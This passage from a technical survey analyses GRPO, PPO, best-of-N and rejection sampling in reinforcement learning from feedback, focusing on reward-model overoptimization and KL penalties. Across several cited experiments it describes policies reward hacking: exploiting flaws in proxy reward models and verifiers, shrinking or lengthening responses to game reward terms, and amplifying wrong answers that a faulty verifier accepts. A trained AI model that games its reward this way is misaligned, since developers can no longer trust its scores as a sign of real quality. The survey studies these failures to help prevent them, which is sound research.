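GRPO gives a group with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 the same advantages as one with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it applies the same optimization pressure to both. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a three-point lead corresponds to a 95% preference for the top response over the bottom one. A lead of 0.03 points corresponds to only 50.7% and could easily be due to reward model error. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this barely reduces the problem. Adding 0.00001 to the variance lowers the top advantage in the 2.00–2.03 group from 1.34 to 1.29.

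The problem probably grows during training. Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The errors then account for 4% of the variance in scores. If training makes the responses more alike and the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.1, errors of the same size account for 80%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps the advantages the same size, whereas without it they would shrink to about a fifth of their earlier size and the policy would change more slowly as the scores became less informative. More samples don't average these errors away, because a reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same response.

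There are also good reasons to divide by the standard deviation. Kaddour compares scores of (1, 0, −1) with scores of (100, 0, −100), which rank three responses identically. Without normalization, the second set would produce a far larger update only because of its units. The units of a learned reward model are somewhat arbitrary and can differ between prompts.

Normalization also limits the effect of a single extreme score. No advantage in a group can exceed √(G−1), which is about 2.65 for G = 8. If seven responses score 0 and the eighth scores 100 by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. In PPO, the same response could produce a very large advantage and destabilize the critic.

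Dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo attempts to flatten the reward. Under Preference as Reward (PAR), the bounded reward of Fu and colleagues, leads of 5, 6, 7 and 8 points over the reference response earn rewards between 0.993 and 1.000. PPO would treat these rewards as nearly equal, but GRPO rescales them to advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The best response gets a smaller advantage than it would from the raw scores, but the overall size of the advantages is the same. This rescaling may be another reason, besides the missing critic, why PAR helped less under GRPO.

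The simplest remedy is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does this, comparing each response's score with the average of the others. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then give advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, and scores of 2.00 to 2.03 give advantages one-hundredth as large. Lian also mentions normalizing over a whole batch of prompts, which keeps the scale consistent while the advantages within a nearly tied group stay close together. Either change should slow the exploitation of small reward-model errors, but it makes the update depend on the scale of the scores again.

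### What β means in GRPO

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, multiplying the reward by ten changes nothing. In PPO, it has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. GRPO's β therefore sets the penalty per unit of KL in standard deviations of reward instead of points.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, express GRPO's penalty as having an effective weight of β·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's scores on the prompt. With β = 0.04, the effective weight is 0.08 on a prompt where σ is 2 and 0.004 where σ is 0.1. In PPO, the weight would be 0.04 on both prompts. As a policy concentrates on similar responses, σ falls, so GRPO's penalty weakens relative to the reward just when the policy has moved far from the reference.

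This happens because the penalty is outside the normalization, so the division rescales only the reward. If training subtracted the penalty from the reward before normalizing, the division would rescale both equally, and the exponential tilt would remain a stationary point. Under the tilt, reward minus penalty is the same for every response, so all the advantages would be zero.

For normally distributed scores and an exact KL penalty, GRPO's optimum has a KL of 1/(2β²) on every prompt, whereas PPO's is σ²/(2β²), which rises with the spread σ of the scores. GRPO would level off at 2 nats with β = 0.5 and at over 300 nats with β = 0.04, the default that Vojnovic and Yun report for the widely used TRL library. Most runs would stop far short of 300 nats.

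Actual GRPO also differs because, as Tang and Munos showed, the gradient of k3 is the gradient of the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. Vojnovic and Yun derive the policy that training would converge to with this gradient.

### What GRPO optimizes

The theory is simplest for pass/fail rewards. Let p be the probability that the policy's response passes. The reward's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so in a large group each passing response has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failing one has −√(p/(1−p)). These are 3 and −0.33 at a pass rate of 10%, and 0.33 and −3 at 90%. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes and penalizes rare failures strongly.

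*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) identifies the objective behind these weights. RLOO follows the gradient of a prompt's pass rate, p. GRPO divides that gradient by √(p(1−p)), which gives the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p). Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO therefore maximizes the average of this arcsine function over prompts instead of the average pass rate. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to the objective, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.020. The extra weight on rare successes helps the policy learn hard problems, but if a flawed checker passes a few wrong answers to a problem the policy can't solve, those answers get the same extra weight.

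Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adds the KL penalty and follows the pass rate from one update to the next. Mroueh assumes that each update reaches the exact optimum for the current advantages, with no clipping. The advantages of passing and failing responses differ by 1/√(p(1−p)), so the optimum is the reference policy with its odds of passing multiplied by an exponential:

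new odds = reference odds × exp(1 / (β·√(p(1−p))))

Here p is the pass rate before the update. With a reference pass rate of 20% and β = 2, successive updates raise the pass rate to 46.6%, lower it to 40.5%, and settle near 40.9%. The ordinary exponential tilt would multiply the odds of passing by exp(1/β) and reach only 29%. Since √(p(1−p)) is never more than 0.5, GRPO at a given β raises the odds of passing at least as much as the tilt does at half that β.

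Mroueh proves that every fixed point of this process has a higher pass rate than the reference policy, provided the reference policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails. The checker decides what counts as a pass, so the proof guarantees a higher proxy reward but not better answers.

To test the theory, Mroueh trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with G = 16, β = 0.1 and a rule-based answer check. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the training data. Success rates on some questions quickly reached 100%, others oscillated, and those that started at zero hardly moved, all of which fits the theory. The final average is weaker evidence because, with β = 0.1, the formula predicts a success rate within a millionth of 100% for any question that the original model answered correctly even once in 50 attempts.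 Many questions must therefore have started at zero or been far from convergence when training ended.

Vojnovic and Yun use the gradient that k3 really gives, and allow any reward. Training settles when every response y satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − a(y)/β)

where a(y) is the response's expected advantage under the final policy. The factor 1/(1 − a(y)/β) takes the place of the exponential tilt's exp(r(y)/β). Its denominator must stay positive, so no response can have an expected advantage of β or more. With β = 0.04 and large groups, no possible response may score more than 0.04 standard deviations above the policy's average. A policy can satisfy this only by putting nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring responses.

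In an example with two possible answers to a prompt, A and B, the reference policy gives A a probability of 1% and the reward model scores A 0.01 points higher than B. With β = 0.04, the exponential tilt raises A's probability to 1.3%. Large-group GRPO settles at 99.8%, and would do so for any score difference in A's favor. With G = 2, GRPO settles at 96%. The advantages are then 1 and −1 unless the scores tie, so only the order of the scores matters, as in best-of-N.

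In the earlier pass/fail example, with a reference rate of 20% and β = 2, this theory gives a pass rate of 45%, close to Mroueh's 40.9%, which differs because Mroueh assumes an exact KL penalty. Both theories ignore clipping and assume that the policy can adjust every response separately and trains until it stops changing. A real run can't raise the probability of an answer it never samples, and it usually stops much earlier. The theories are therefore better evidence of the direction in which GRPO changes the policy than of the size of the change.

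Vojnovic and Yun also examine GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The reward term is then the ordinary expected reward multiplied by 1 − 1/G. If the penalty is also corrected to give the usual KL, training settles at an exponential tilt, and β means nearly the same thing as in PPO. The factor of 1 − 1/G makes the penalty effectively twice as strong for G = 2 but only 14% stronger for G = 8.

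### Varying G and β in practice

Lian varied both settings while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rule-based reward on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Groups of four gave higher accuracy than groups of two, but groups of eight were only marginally better than groups of four. Larger groups also had lower KL from the reference policy, whereas in best-of-N the KL rises with n. Small groups give noisy advantage estimates, which add noise to the updates and move the policy without improving it.

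A stronger KL penalty reduced the KL, but accuracy was highest at moderate penalty weights (β) of 0.0075 and 0.01. Accuracy was much lower at β = 0.04, although DeepSeekMath had used that value with G = 64 on a larger model. At high β, the penalty stopped the policy from learning the task. The decline wasn't overoptimization, since the reward checked the answer directly.

Weights below 0.0075 did not improve accuracy further, and the responses became shorter, sometimes with no reasoning. Lian calls this reward hacking and attributes it to the averaging within each response. Giving more weight to the part of the reward that checked the format countered it. The shorter answers were worse only if the reasoning had value beyond producing the answer, which the accuracy score doesn't measure.

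Removing the KL penalty can also cause failures unrelated to flaws in the reward. Kaddour trained small transformers to reverse a sequence and rewarded only perfect reversals, with eight responses per prompt. For sequences of seven tokens, GRPO's error rate was 14.5% with the penalty and 66.6% without it. For eight tokens, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. The reward measured exactly the intended goal, so the penalty must have helped by stabilizing training. If a GRPO run deteriorates without a KL penalty, the policy has therefore not necessarily exploited its reward.

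### Overoptimization of learned reward models

Fu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on learned rewards. They repeated their dialogue experiment with GRPO, using groups of five responses. GPT-5-nano again judged the results, on 256 test prompts.

| Base model | Learning rate | Result with the ordinary proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | stable, with a slight divergence between proxy reward and win rate late in training |
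| Gemma2-9B | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | win rate fell slightly from about step 3,400 to 4,200 while proxy reward rose |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | win rate fell from about 68% to 52% between steps 1,700 and 4,200 while proxy reward rose |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | both improved, and the win rate reached about 84% |

The Llama run is a clear case of overoptimization. Its win rate fell by 16 percentage points, which chance can't easily explain, because the standard error with 256 prompts is about three points. Chance could explain much of the slight declines in the Gemma runs. Proxy reward didn't collapse in any of the four runs, which supports the view that the collapses under PPO came from the critic. Without a critic, the policy kept optimizing the proxy successfully, and in the Llama run this lowered the win rate.

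The learning rate alone can't explain the differences, since Qwen had the highest and showed no lasting decline. PAR reduced Llama's decline but didn't prevent it, and Llama finished with a win rate of about 62%. Qwen finished slightly lower with PAR, at 81%, than with the ordinary reward. These runs show that GRPO can overoptimize a learned reward model, but Fu and colleagues report no KL for them, so it's unclear how far the policy had moved when that happened.

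### Failures with hand-built rewards

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes/no legal questions with a deliberately bad proxy reward, which counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. The run used G = 8, β = 0.02 and 476 training steps. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers. The share of responses containing an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

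The responses grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and the software cut them off at 256. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, so the cutoff may have removed it from many responses. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid answering. The reward caused the failure either way, because it kept encouraging responses too long for the limit. But a higher limit might have made the fall in accuracy much smaller.

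Normalization may explain why length grew so much even though it had the smallest weight in the reward, 0.3 compared with 1.0 for citations and 0.7 for legal terms. In a group where no response contains a citation or a legal term, length alone determines the advantages and its weight cancels out. Such groups were probably common at first, since the original model averaged only 0.06 citations and 0.09 legal terms per response.

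Accuracy had already fallen early in the run. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it dropped from 50.0% at step 15 to 44.0% at step 30 and 33.3% at step 45, while the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.0073. If these KL values are per-token averages, as training software often reports, the last one amounts to about one nat for a response of 150 tokens. The experiment had only one random seed. It also lacked the usual early rise in true reward, as expected when the proxy never measured correctness. The experiment therefore shows how quickly GRPO can exploit an obvious flaw, but gives little idea of when a reasonably good reward model would fail.

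*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of failure. The researchers trained models to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the evidence. Their reward combined fixed rules with scores from a model that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, so it was partly learned, but not from human preferences. Each GRPO group had four responses.

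In Mohsin and colleagues' first version, the mean reward rose and then collapsed. By step 400, the average response had shrunk to under 60 tokens and the KL had jumped to 0.74. They then gave zero reward to responses under 60 words, set β to 0.2 and began training with a round of supervised fine-tuning. The final runs were stable, with an average KL of 0.004 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.003 for a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. Because they made several changes, the experiment can't isolate the effect of β. The first version's collapse also isn't overoptimization in the usual sense, because the reward it was trained to maximize fell.

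They attribute the collapse to the short responses all receiving similar rewards, which made the standard deviation approach zero and the gradient vanish. But the gradient vanishes only if the rewards are exactly equal, or so close that the small constant in the denominator dominates. Otherwise, dividing by the standard deviation would scale tiny reward differences up to full-sized advantages, and GRPO would keep updating the policy on noise. That would fit the rising KL better, because if the reward gradient vanished, the KL penalty could pull the policy back toward the reference unopposed.

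## The methods compared on the same reward

The experiments described so far used different models, rewards and judges, so their results can't be used to rank the four methods. Ranking them requires experiments in which they start from the same reference policy and optimize the same reward.

In theory, the differences should be small. The table assumes that training works perfectly and that proxy scores are normally distributed.

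| Method | Samples per prompt | KL (nats) | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | KL above the frontier (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.28 |
| Three rounds of best-of-4 | 12 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.43 |
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.5 | depends on training | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

The last column compares each method's KL divergence with the minimum needed to get the same reward. On the frontier, a gain of g standard deviations requires g²/2 nats. Best-of-16's gain required 1.56 nats, and it used 0.28 more.

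This excess has an exact meaning. For any policy π, let π* be the exponential tilt with the same expected proxy reward. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π_ref)

This is because the log of π/π_ref is the sum of the log of π/π* and the log of π*/π_ref. The second term equals r/β − ln Z, so its average depends only on the expected reward, which is the same for both policies. The excess is therefore the KL between the policy and the tilt, and switching to the tilt would remove it without lowering the expected reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a similar split to relate best-of-n to the tilt for very long responses.

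Two methods with the same average reward can still differ in how often they produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly. At an average gain of 1.77 standard deviations, 11% of the tilt's responses score more than 3 standard deviations above the original average, compared with 2% for best-of-16, because the tilt leaves the spread of scores unchanged while best-of-16 roughly halves it. If a reward model is reliable up to 3 standard deviations and wrong beyond that, the tilt produces wrongly scored responses about five times as often.

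### PPO and best-of-N

Gao and colleagues made the first careful comparison, using best-of-N and PPO without a KL penalty on the same proxy reward models. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the reference policy to achieve the same gain, and its gold reward started to fall at a much higher KL. They explain that best-of-N searches close to the reference policy, while PPO's changes to the policy accumulate from step to step. Lambert repeats the finding as a general difference between best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

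The identity above implies that PPO's extra KL came from changes that weren't needed to reach its proxy reward. For instance, a policy might settle on one of several phrasings that the reward model scores the same.

The two methods looked much more similar when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. We would expect this of methods that select responses only by their score, such as best-of-N and the tilt, because their gold reward depends only on the mix of scores they end up with. PPO apparently doesn't quite work this way, since early in training it needed more proxy reward than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, but later its gold reward peaked higher.

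Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. PPO may have produced a different spread of scores, or it may have favoured different kinds of response among those with the same score. They also don't quantify the similarity, and their graph omits PPO's results beyond a proxy reward of 1.6.

The KL penalty moved PPO closer to the frontier but left gold reward at a given KL unchanged. Commenting online as leogao, Gao guessed that this was because penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL and exploit the proxy further in those steps. Gao added that the result also appeared in other environments, but not with every choice of hyperparameters. Even with the penalty, PPO used much more KL than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward.

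Best-of-N is limited in practice by the number of samples it needs, a limit PPO doesn't share. With normally distributed scores, best-of-N would need about two million samples per prompt to gain five standard deviations, whereas the tilt reaches the same gain at β = 0.2.

*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a similar limit for a model that writes programs to draw images. It compares best-of-N at early and later checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run. The later checkpoints were ahead, but their lead shrank as N grew and, according to straight-line fits, would vanish at between a million and 100 million samples. The paper concludes that the early checkpoint would need about a million samples to match 1,000 training steps. But the calculation gives both checkpoints N samples, so it overstates how many the early one needs to match a single response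 from the later one. The limit also varies greatly between tasks. For mathematics, the paper cites a crossover at only 100 to 1,000 samples.

### The most reward a given KL can buy

Gao and colleagues showed that PPO was less efficient than best-of-N, but they didn't calculate the frontier, so they couldn't show how far either method was from it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frontier using only samples from the reference policy.

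They start from the tilt, whose log density ratio is r(y)/β − ln Z. Averaging this over the tilt's own responses gives the usual KL, and averaging it over the reference policy's responses gives the KL in the other direction, with a minus sign:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = (average reward under π*)/β − ln Z

−KL(π_ref ‖ π*) = (average reward under π_ref)/β − ln Z

Subtracting the second line from the first removes ln Z and leaves

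gain in reward = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, here without the weights that BOND puts on its two terms. In the two-response example from the first section, optimization raised the probability of the better response from 0.5 to 0.9. The two KLs were 0.368 and 0.511 nats, and the tilt that makes this change has β = 0.455. Multiplying the sum of the KLs by β gives 0.40, which is exactly the gain in reward.

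The square-root bound gives 0.43 here. It is exact for normally distributed scores because the two KLs are then equal, but the new formula is exact for any distribution.

By itself, the formula can't predict anything, since calculating the two KLs requires the optimized policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance over the reference policy's responses. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z be the tilt's density ratio, and let q be any measure of quality. Then

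gain in q = covariance of q and w under π_ref

The average of q under the tilt equals the average of q·w under the reference policy. Since w averages 1 under the reference policy, subtracting that policy's average of q leaves the covariance of q and w. In the two-response example, w is 1.8 for the better response and 0.2 for the other. Their rewards are 1 and 0, so the covariance is again 0.40.

The measure q can differ from the reward that the policy optimizes. If q is the gold reward and r the proxy, the covariance predicts how an ideal optimizer would affect gold reward. Suppose three equally likely responses have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and gold rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. The predicted gold gain is 0.060 at β = 2, 0.077 at β = 1 and 0.051 at β = 0.5, so the proxy is already overoptimized at β = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using this calculation to choose between reward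 models without training a policy against each, although it requires gold scores for a sample of responses.

They also conclude that the gold reward lost to proxy errors grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β, but this is true of the weights, not the loss. An error of e points multiplies a response's weight by exp(e/β), but the loss can't exceed the range of the gold reward, and an error that is the same for every response has no effect.

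To estimate the frontier, they draw many responses to each prompt and weight each one by exp(r/β). The weighted average score minus the ordinary average estimates the gain. The weighted average score divided by β, minus the log of the average weight, estimates the KL. Repeating this for values of β from 0.01 to 10 traces the curve. Over most of the range, 1,000 responses per prompt gave almost the same curve as 10,000.

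### Four methods against the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then tested how close best-of-N, GRPO, PPO and DPO come to the frontier. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model. They used a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter policy to respond safely to prompts that invite harmful answers. They tried many settings for each training method and values of n up to 10,000 for best-of-N. The table shows the largest gain in the optimized reward up to 9.14 nats on the safety task and 7.96 nats on the summaries.

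| Method | Safety | Share of limit | Summaries | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

Best-of-N stayed close to the limit across the KL range, and the trained policies were well below it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the two best PPO runs on summaries out of their main comparison because the results were so noisy. Without those runs, PPO's largest gain is 0.187, or 48% of the limit.

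The evidence for best-of-N is weaker at the high-KL end. Weights on 10,000 samples can't represent a KL above ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats, and the estimated safety frontier ends at 9.14. At that point nearly all the weight is on the highest-scoring sample for each prompt, which best-of-10,000 would also select. Best-of-N would therefore nearly match the estimated frontier there even if the true frontier were higher. The agreement at lower KL is more informative, and it fits the 91% to 95% calculated earlier for normally distributed scores.

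The ranking of the trained policies is also uncertain. DPO never used the reward it was evaluated on, so part of its shortfall may reflect a different objective rather than inefficient training. GRPO had a larger maximum gain than PPO on both tasks, but PPO had a larger area under the reward-KL curve, on average over five random seeds. Which method looks more efficient therefore depends on how one summarizes the curve.

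These results measure only how efficiently each method raises the reward it optimizes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't measure gold reward in this experiment, so the results don't show that best-of-N is safer than PPO or GRPO at the same KL.

### Why the trained policies fall short

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the shortfall a structural limitation of these training methods, but they leave its cause to future work. Stopping too early can't explain it alone, because in the simplified policy gradient described for PPO, every intermediate policy is an exponential tilt and lies on the frontier. The shortfall has to come from something the simplified version leaves out, such as noisy gradients or parameters shared by all responses.

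Poor tuning could explain part of PPO's result. Its largest gain on the safety task ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 over 13 runs, so a wider search might have found better settings. GRPO's 13 runs all fell between 1.886 and 2.117, which makes a much better setting nearby less likely. But the search covered only a narrow range of learning rates, and two GRPO runs with the same listed settings reached 2.104 and 1.909, a difference nearly as large as the range across all 13 runs.

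Another possible reason is that the policies were trained with too few samples per prompt. GRPO usually drew 16 responses to a prompt at a time, while best-of-N chose from as many as 10,000. But in the one direct comparison on the safety task, raising GRPO's number of responses from 16 to 64 increased the largest gain only from 2.066 to 2.083. Best-of-N also has the advantage of using the reward model on every prompt it answers, while a trained policy has one attempt and must rely on what it learned from the reward model in training.

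The scale of the rewards may matter too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite Balashankar and colleagues, who closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-N by calibrating the reward before training. Calibration puts the scores for different prompts on a common scale, so a few prompts with widely spread scores don't dominate the updates.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether a better algorithm would help. J-BOND was more efficient than REINFORCE, but the method in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* was no more efficient than PPO, although it used default settings tuned for PPO.

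Best-of-N's efficiency is also expensive: getting close to the limit at high KL took nearly 10,000 responses per prompt.

### Gold reward under PPO and GRPO

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closer to comparing overoptimization itself. The researchers trained policies with PPO, GRPO and several more cautious methods against the same proxy, then scored them with a separate gold reward model. They repeated this with proxies of different quality.

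With a small proxy reward model not trained on gold-labelled comparisons, the methods' gold rewards differed widely and overoptimization was strong. After the same proxy was trained on such comparisons, several gold-reward curves still peaked and then flattened or fell while proxy reward kept rising. A larger proxy matched the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, and all the methods gave similar gold rewards with it. The choice of method therefore seems to matter most when the reward model is poor, and a comparison on one reward model may not hold for another.

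### GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

None of these comparisons includes rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares it with GRPO, but the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether the final answer is right. With no learned reward model to exploit, the experiment shows how well each method improves accuracy but not how soon it overoptimizes.

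Both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to 100 counting problems. In a typical problem, the model has to filter and transform a range of integers, then compute something like the sum or median of the result. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew 192 responses to each problem from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight problems and eight responses per problem, without a KL penalty. On the easy and mixed problem sets, each method sampled 19,200 responses in total.

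The third set, called "curated", contained the 73 problems that the original model had solved at least once but not every time in eight attempts. These are the problems that give GRPO a signal at the start of training. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems, averaged over three random seeds. The original model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO's lead (points) |
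|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Tuning doesn't explain GRPO's lead, since Chaudhry ran 27 tuning experiments for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and none for GRPO. GRPO's responses were longer, and more of them reached the length limit and were counted as wrong. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points even if every cut-off response from rejection-sampling fine-tuning were counted as right and every one from GRPO as wrong.

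The lead is large mainly because one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning hardly improved on the original model. Most of its training examples came from problems the model could already solve. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses. GRPO draws the same number of responses each time it uses a problem, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives rare successes extra weight. As this would suggest, its gains were concentrated on hard test problems, where accuracy rose from 29% to 58% after training on the mixed set. Chaudhry suggests that capping examples per problem might narrow the gap, as it did for the code verifier in *Aletheia*.

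Chaudhry also ran three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the curated problems, sampling from the latest policy each time. This raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Evaluating the same model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points, which is only slightly less than this gain.

Further rounds could help with this pass/fail reward only because the first round imitated the correct responses imperfectly. They might make a larger difference with a learned reward model, because optimization pressure compounds over rounds.

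Several differences could explain the other 7.7 points, and the experiment can't separate their effects. GRPO also learned from wrong answers, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and sampled more responses to the curated problems.

Other evidence suggests that rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't have to lag so far behind. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3% accuracy on mathematics problems when trained with RAFT and 52.5% with PPO. Correcting for outdated samples and clipping the updates, as PPO does, raised RAFT to 56.1%. This version learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Chaudhry points out that these runs resampled from the current policy at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems, so the results needn't conflict.

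Best-of-N did better than either method when it could use the verifier. On 100 of the test problems, the original model solved 98% within 64 attempts. The GRPO policies got 70% to 77% of single sampled attempts right and solved about 96% of the problems within 64 attempts. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but didn't increase the number it could solve within 64 attempts.

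### One policy for many prompts

Best-of-N selects a response to each prompt separately, whereas a trained policy uses the same parameters for all prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that this difference can make a policy exploit a faulty reward either more or less than best-of-N would.

Suppose a verifier accepts two answers to a problem, one right and one wrong, to which the original model gives probabilities of 30% and 10%. Both answers earn the same reward, so the exponential tilt multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. A quarter of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, as in the original model, however strong the optimization. The same is true of best-of-N if it breaks ties at random, and of rejection-sampling fine-tuning if the fine-tuned model imitates the accepted samples perfectly.

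Policy-gradient training can change that proportion, because an update on one problem also affects the others. Suppose the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on a share u of prompts, and the model is equally likely to give this answer on every prompt and passes half the time overall. The answer's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 where the verifier accepts it and −0.5 where the verifier rejects it. If updates carry over equally between prompts, the average push is u − 0.5. Training therefore makes the wrong answer rarer if u is a quarter and more common if u is three quarters. Once the pass rate reaches 80%, the average push is u − 0.8, so even an answer accepted on three quarters of prompts starts to become rarer.

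Li and colleagues tested this on 64 multiplication problems with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem in every condition, so its error rate stayed the same, and the conditions differed only in how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Supervised training had first taught the model to give these wrong answers occasionally, and they made up about 12.8% of its accepted answers.

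When each problem had its own wrong answer (u = 1/64), wrong answers made up 2.5% of accepted answers after training, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all problems shared the same wrong answer (u = 1), the figures were 16.0% and 84.0%. The increase at u = 1 is uncertain because the ten runs varied widely and their median was below the starting value. The result was clearer for GRPO with groups of eight, where the share of wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points at u = 1/64, rose by 66 points at u = 1, and did not change at a u of about 0.27.

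The effect of u almost disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network, which is strong evidence that shared parameters caused it. With separate copies, the share of wrong answers fell by 9 points even at u = 1. Policy gradients favour whichever accepted answer is already more likely, and that was usually the right one.

The outcome depends not only on u but also on the learning rate and on where the model tends to give the wrong answer. With larger learning rates, training amplified even wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only one problem. If the model gives a wrong answer mainly on prompts where the verifier accepts it, few prompts push that answer down, and the effective u is higher than a simple count would give. Li and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty returned the proportion of wrong answers to its original level. At u = 1/64, this undid a useful correction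 and lowered true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a case of strong amplification. GRPO training against a faulty verifier, with only 320 sampled responses per run, raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the rate of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. If training had kept the original proportion of right and wrong answers among accepted responses, the rate of correct answers would have risen to about 44%. The paper doesn't report how widely the accepted errors were shared between prompts, so sharing is only a possible cause.

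Nobody seems to have tested the effect with a learned reward model, but it could help explain two earlier findings. A reward model that overrates lists probably does so on most prompts, which corresponds to a high u. Training would then exploit the error more than best-of-N does, as Wang and colleagues found for formatting. Errors that affect only a few prompts have a low u, and training on other prompts would partly correct them. That may be one reason PPO reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-N in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

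The effect also changes which reward errors are most worth fixing. Li and colleagues used a verifier that accepted one wrong answer on every problem and another that was specific to each problem, then removed one kind of error or the other, the same number in each case. At the learning rate they picked with their selection rule, removing the shared error left true accuracy 8 points higher than removing the specific ones. At a learning rate three times as large, the difference was 38 points. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching only that reward would not have noticed the difference.

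## When KL divergence predicts overoptimization and when it does not

KL divergence from the reference policy predicts overoptimization fairly well as long as the method, the reward model and the starting policy stay the same. It can fail badly when any of them changes, because it measures how far a policy has moved but not in which direction. The main alternative, chi-squared divergence, is far more sensitive to responses that were rare before optimization made them common. It supports guarantees that KL can't, but it is much harder to measure.

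### The record within one method

The best early evidence that KL predicts overoptimization is that Gao and colleagues' best-of-N law held beyond the range of data used to choose it, and that gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for policies of different sizes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended this evidence to DPO, which needs no separate reward model, and to IPO and SLiC, two related methods with different loss functions. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts under seven strengths of KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL increased, the win rate generally rose and then fell. Among models of the same size, the win rate had little or no relation to the training loss or the policy's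 accuracy at ranking preference pairs, which developers might otherwise monitor.

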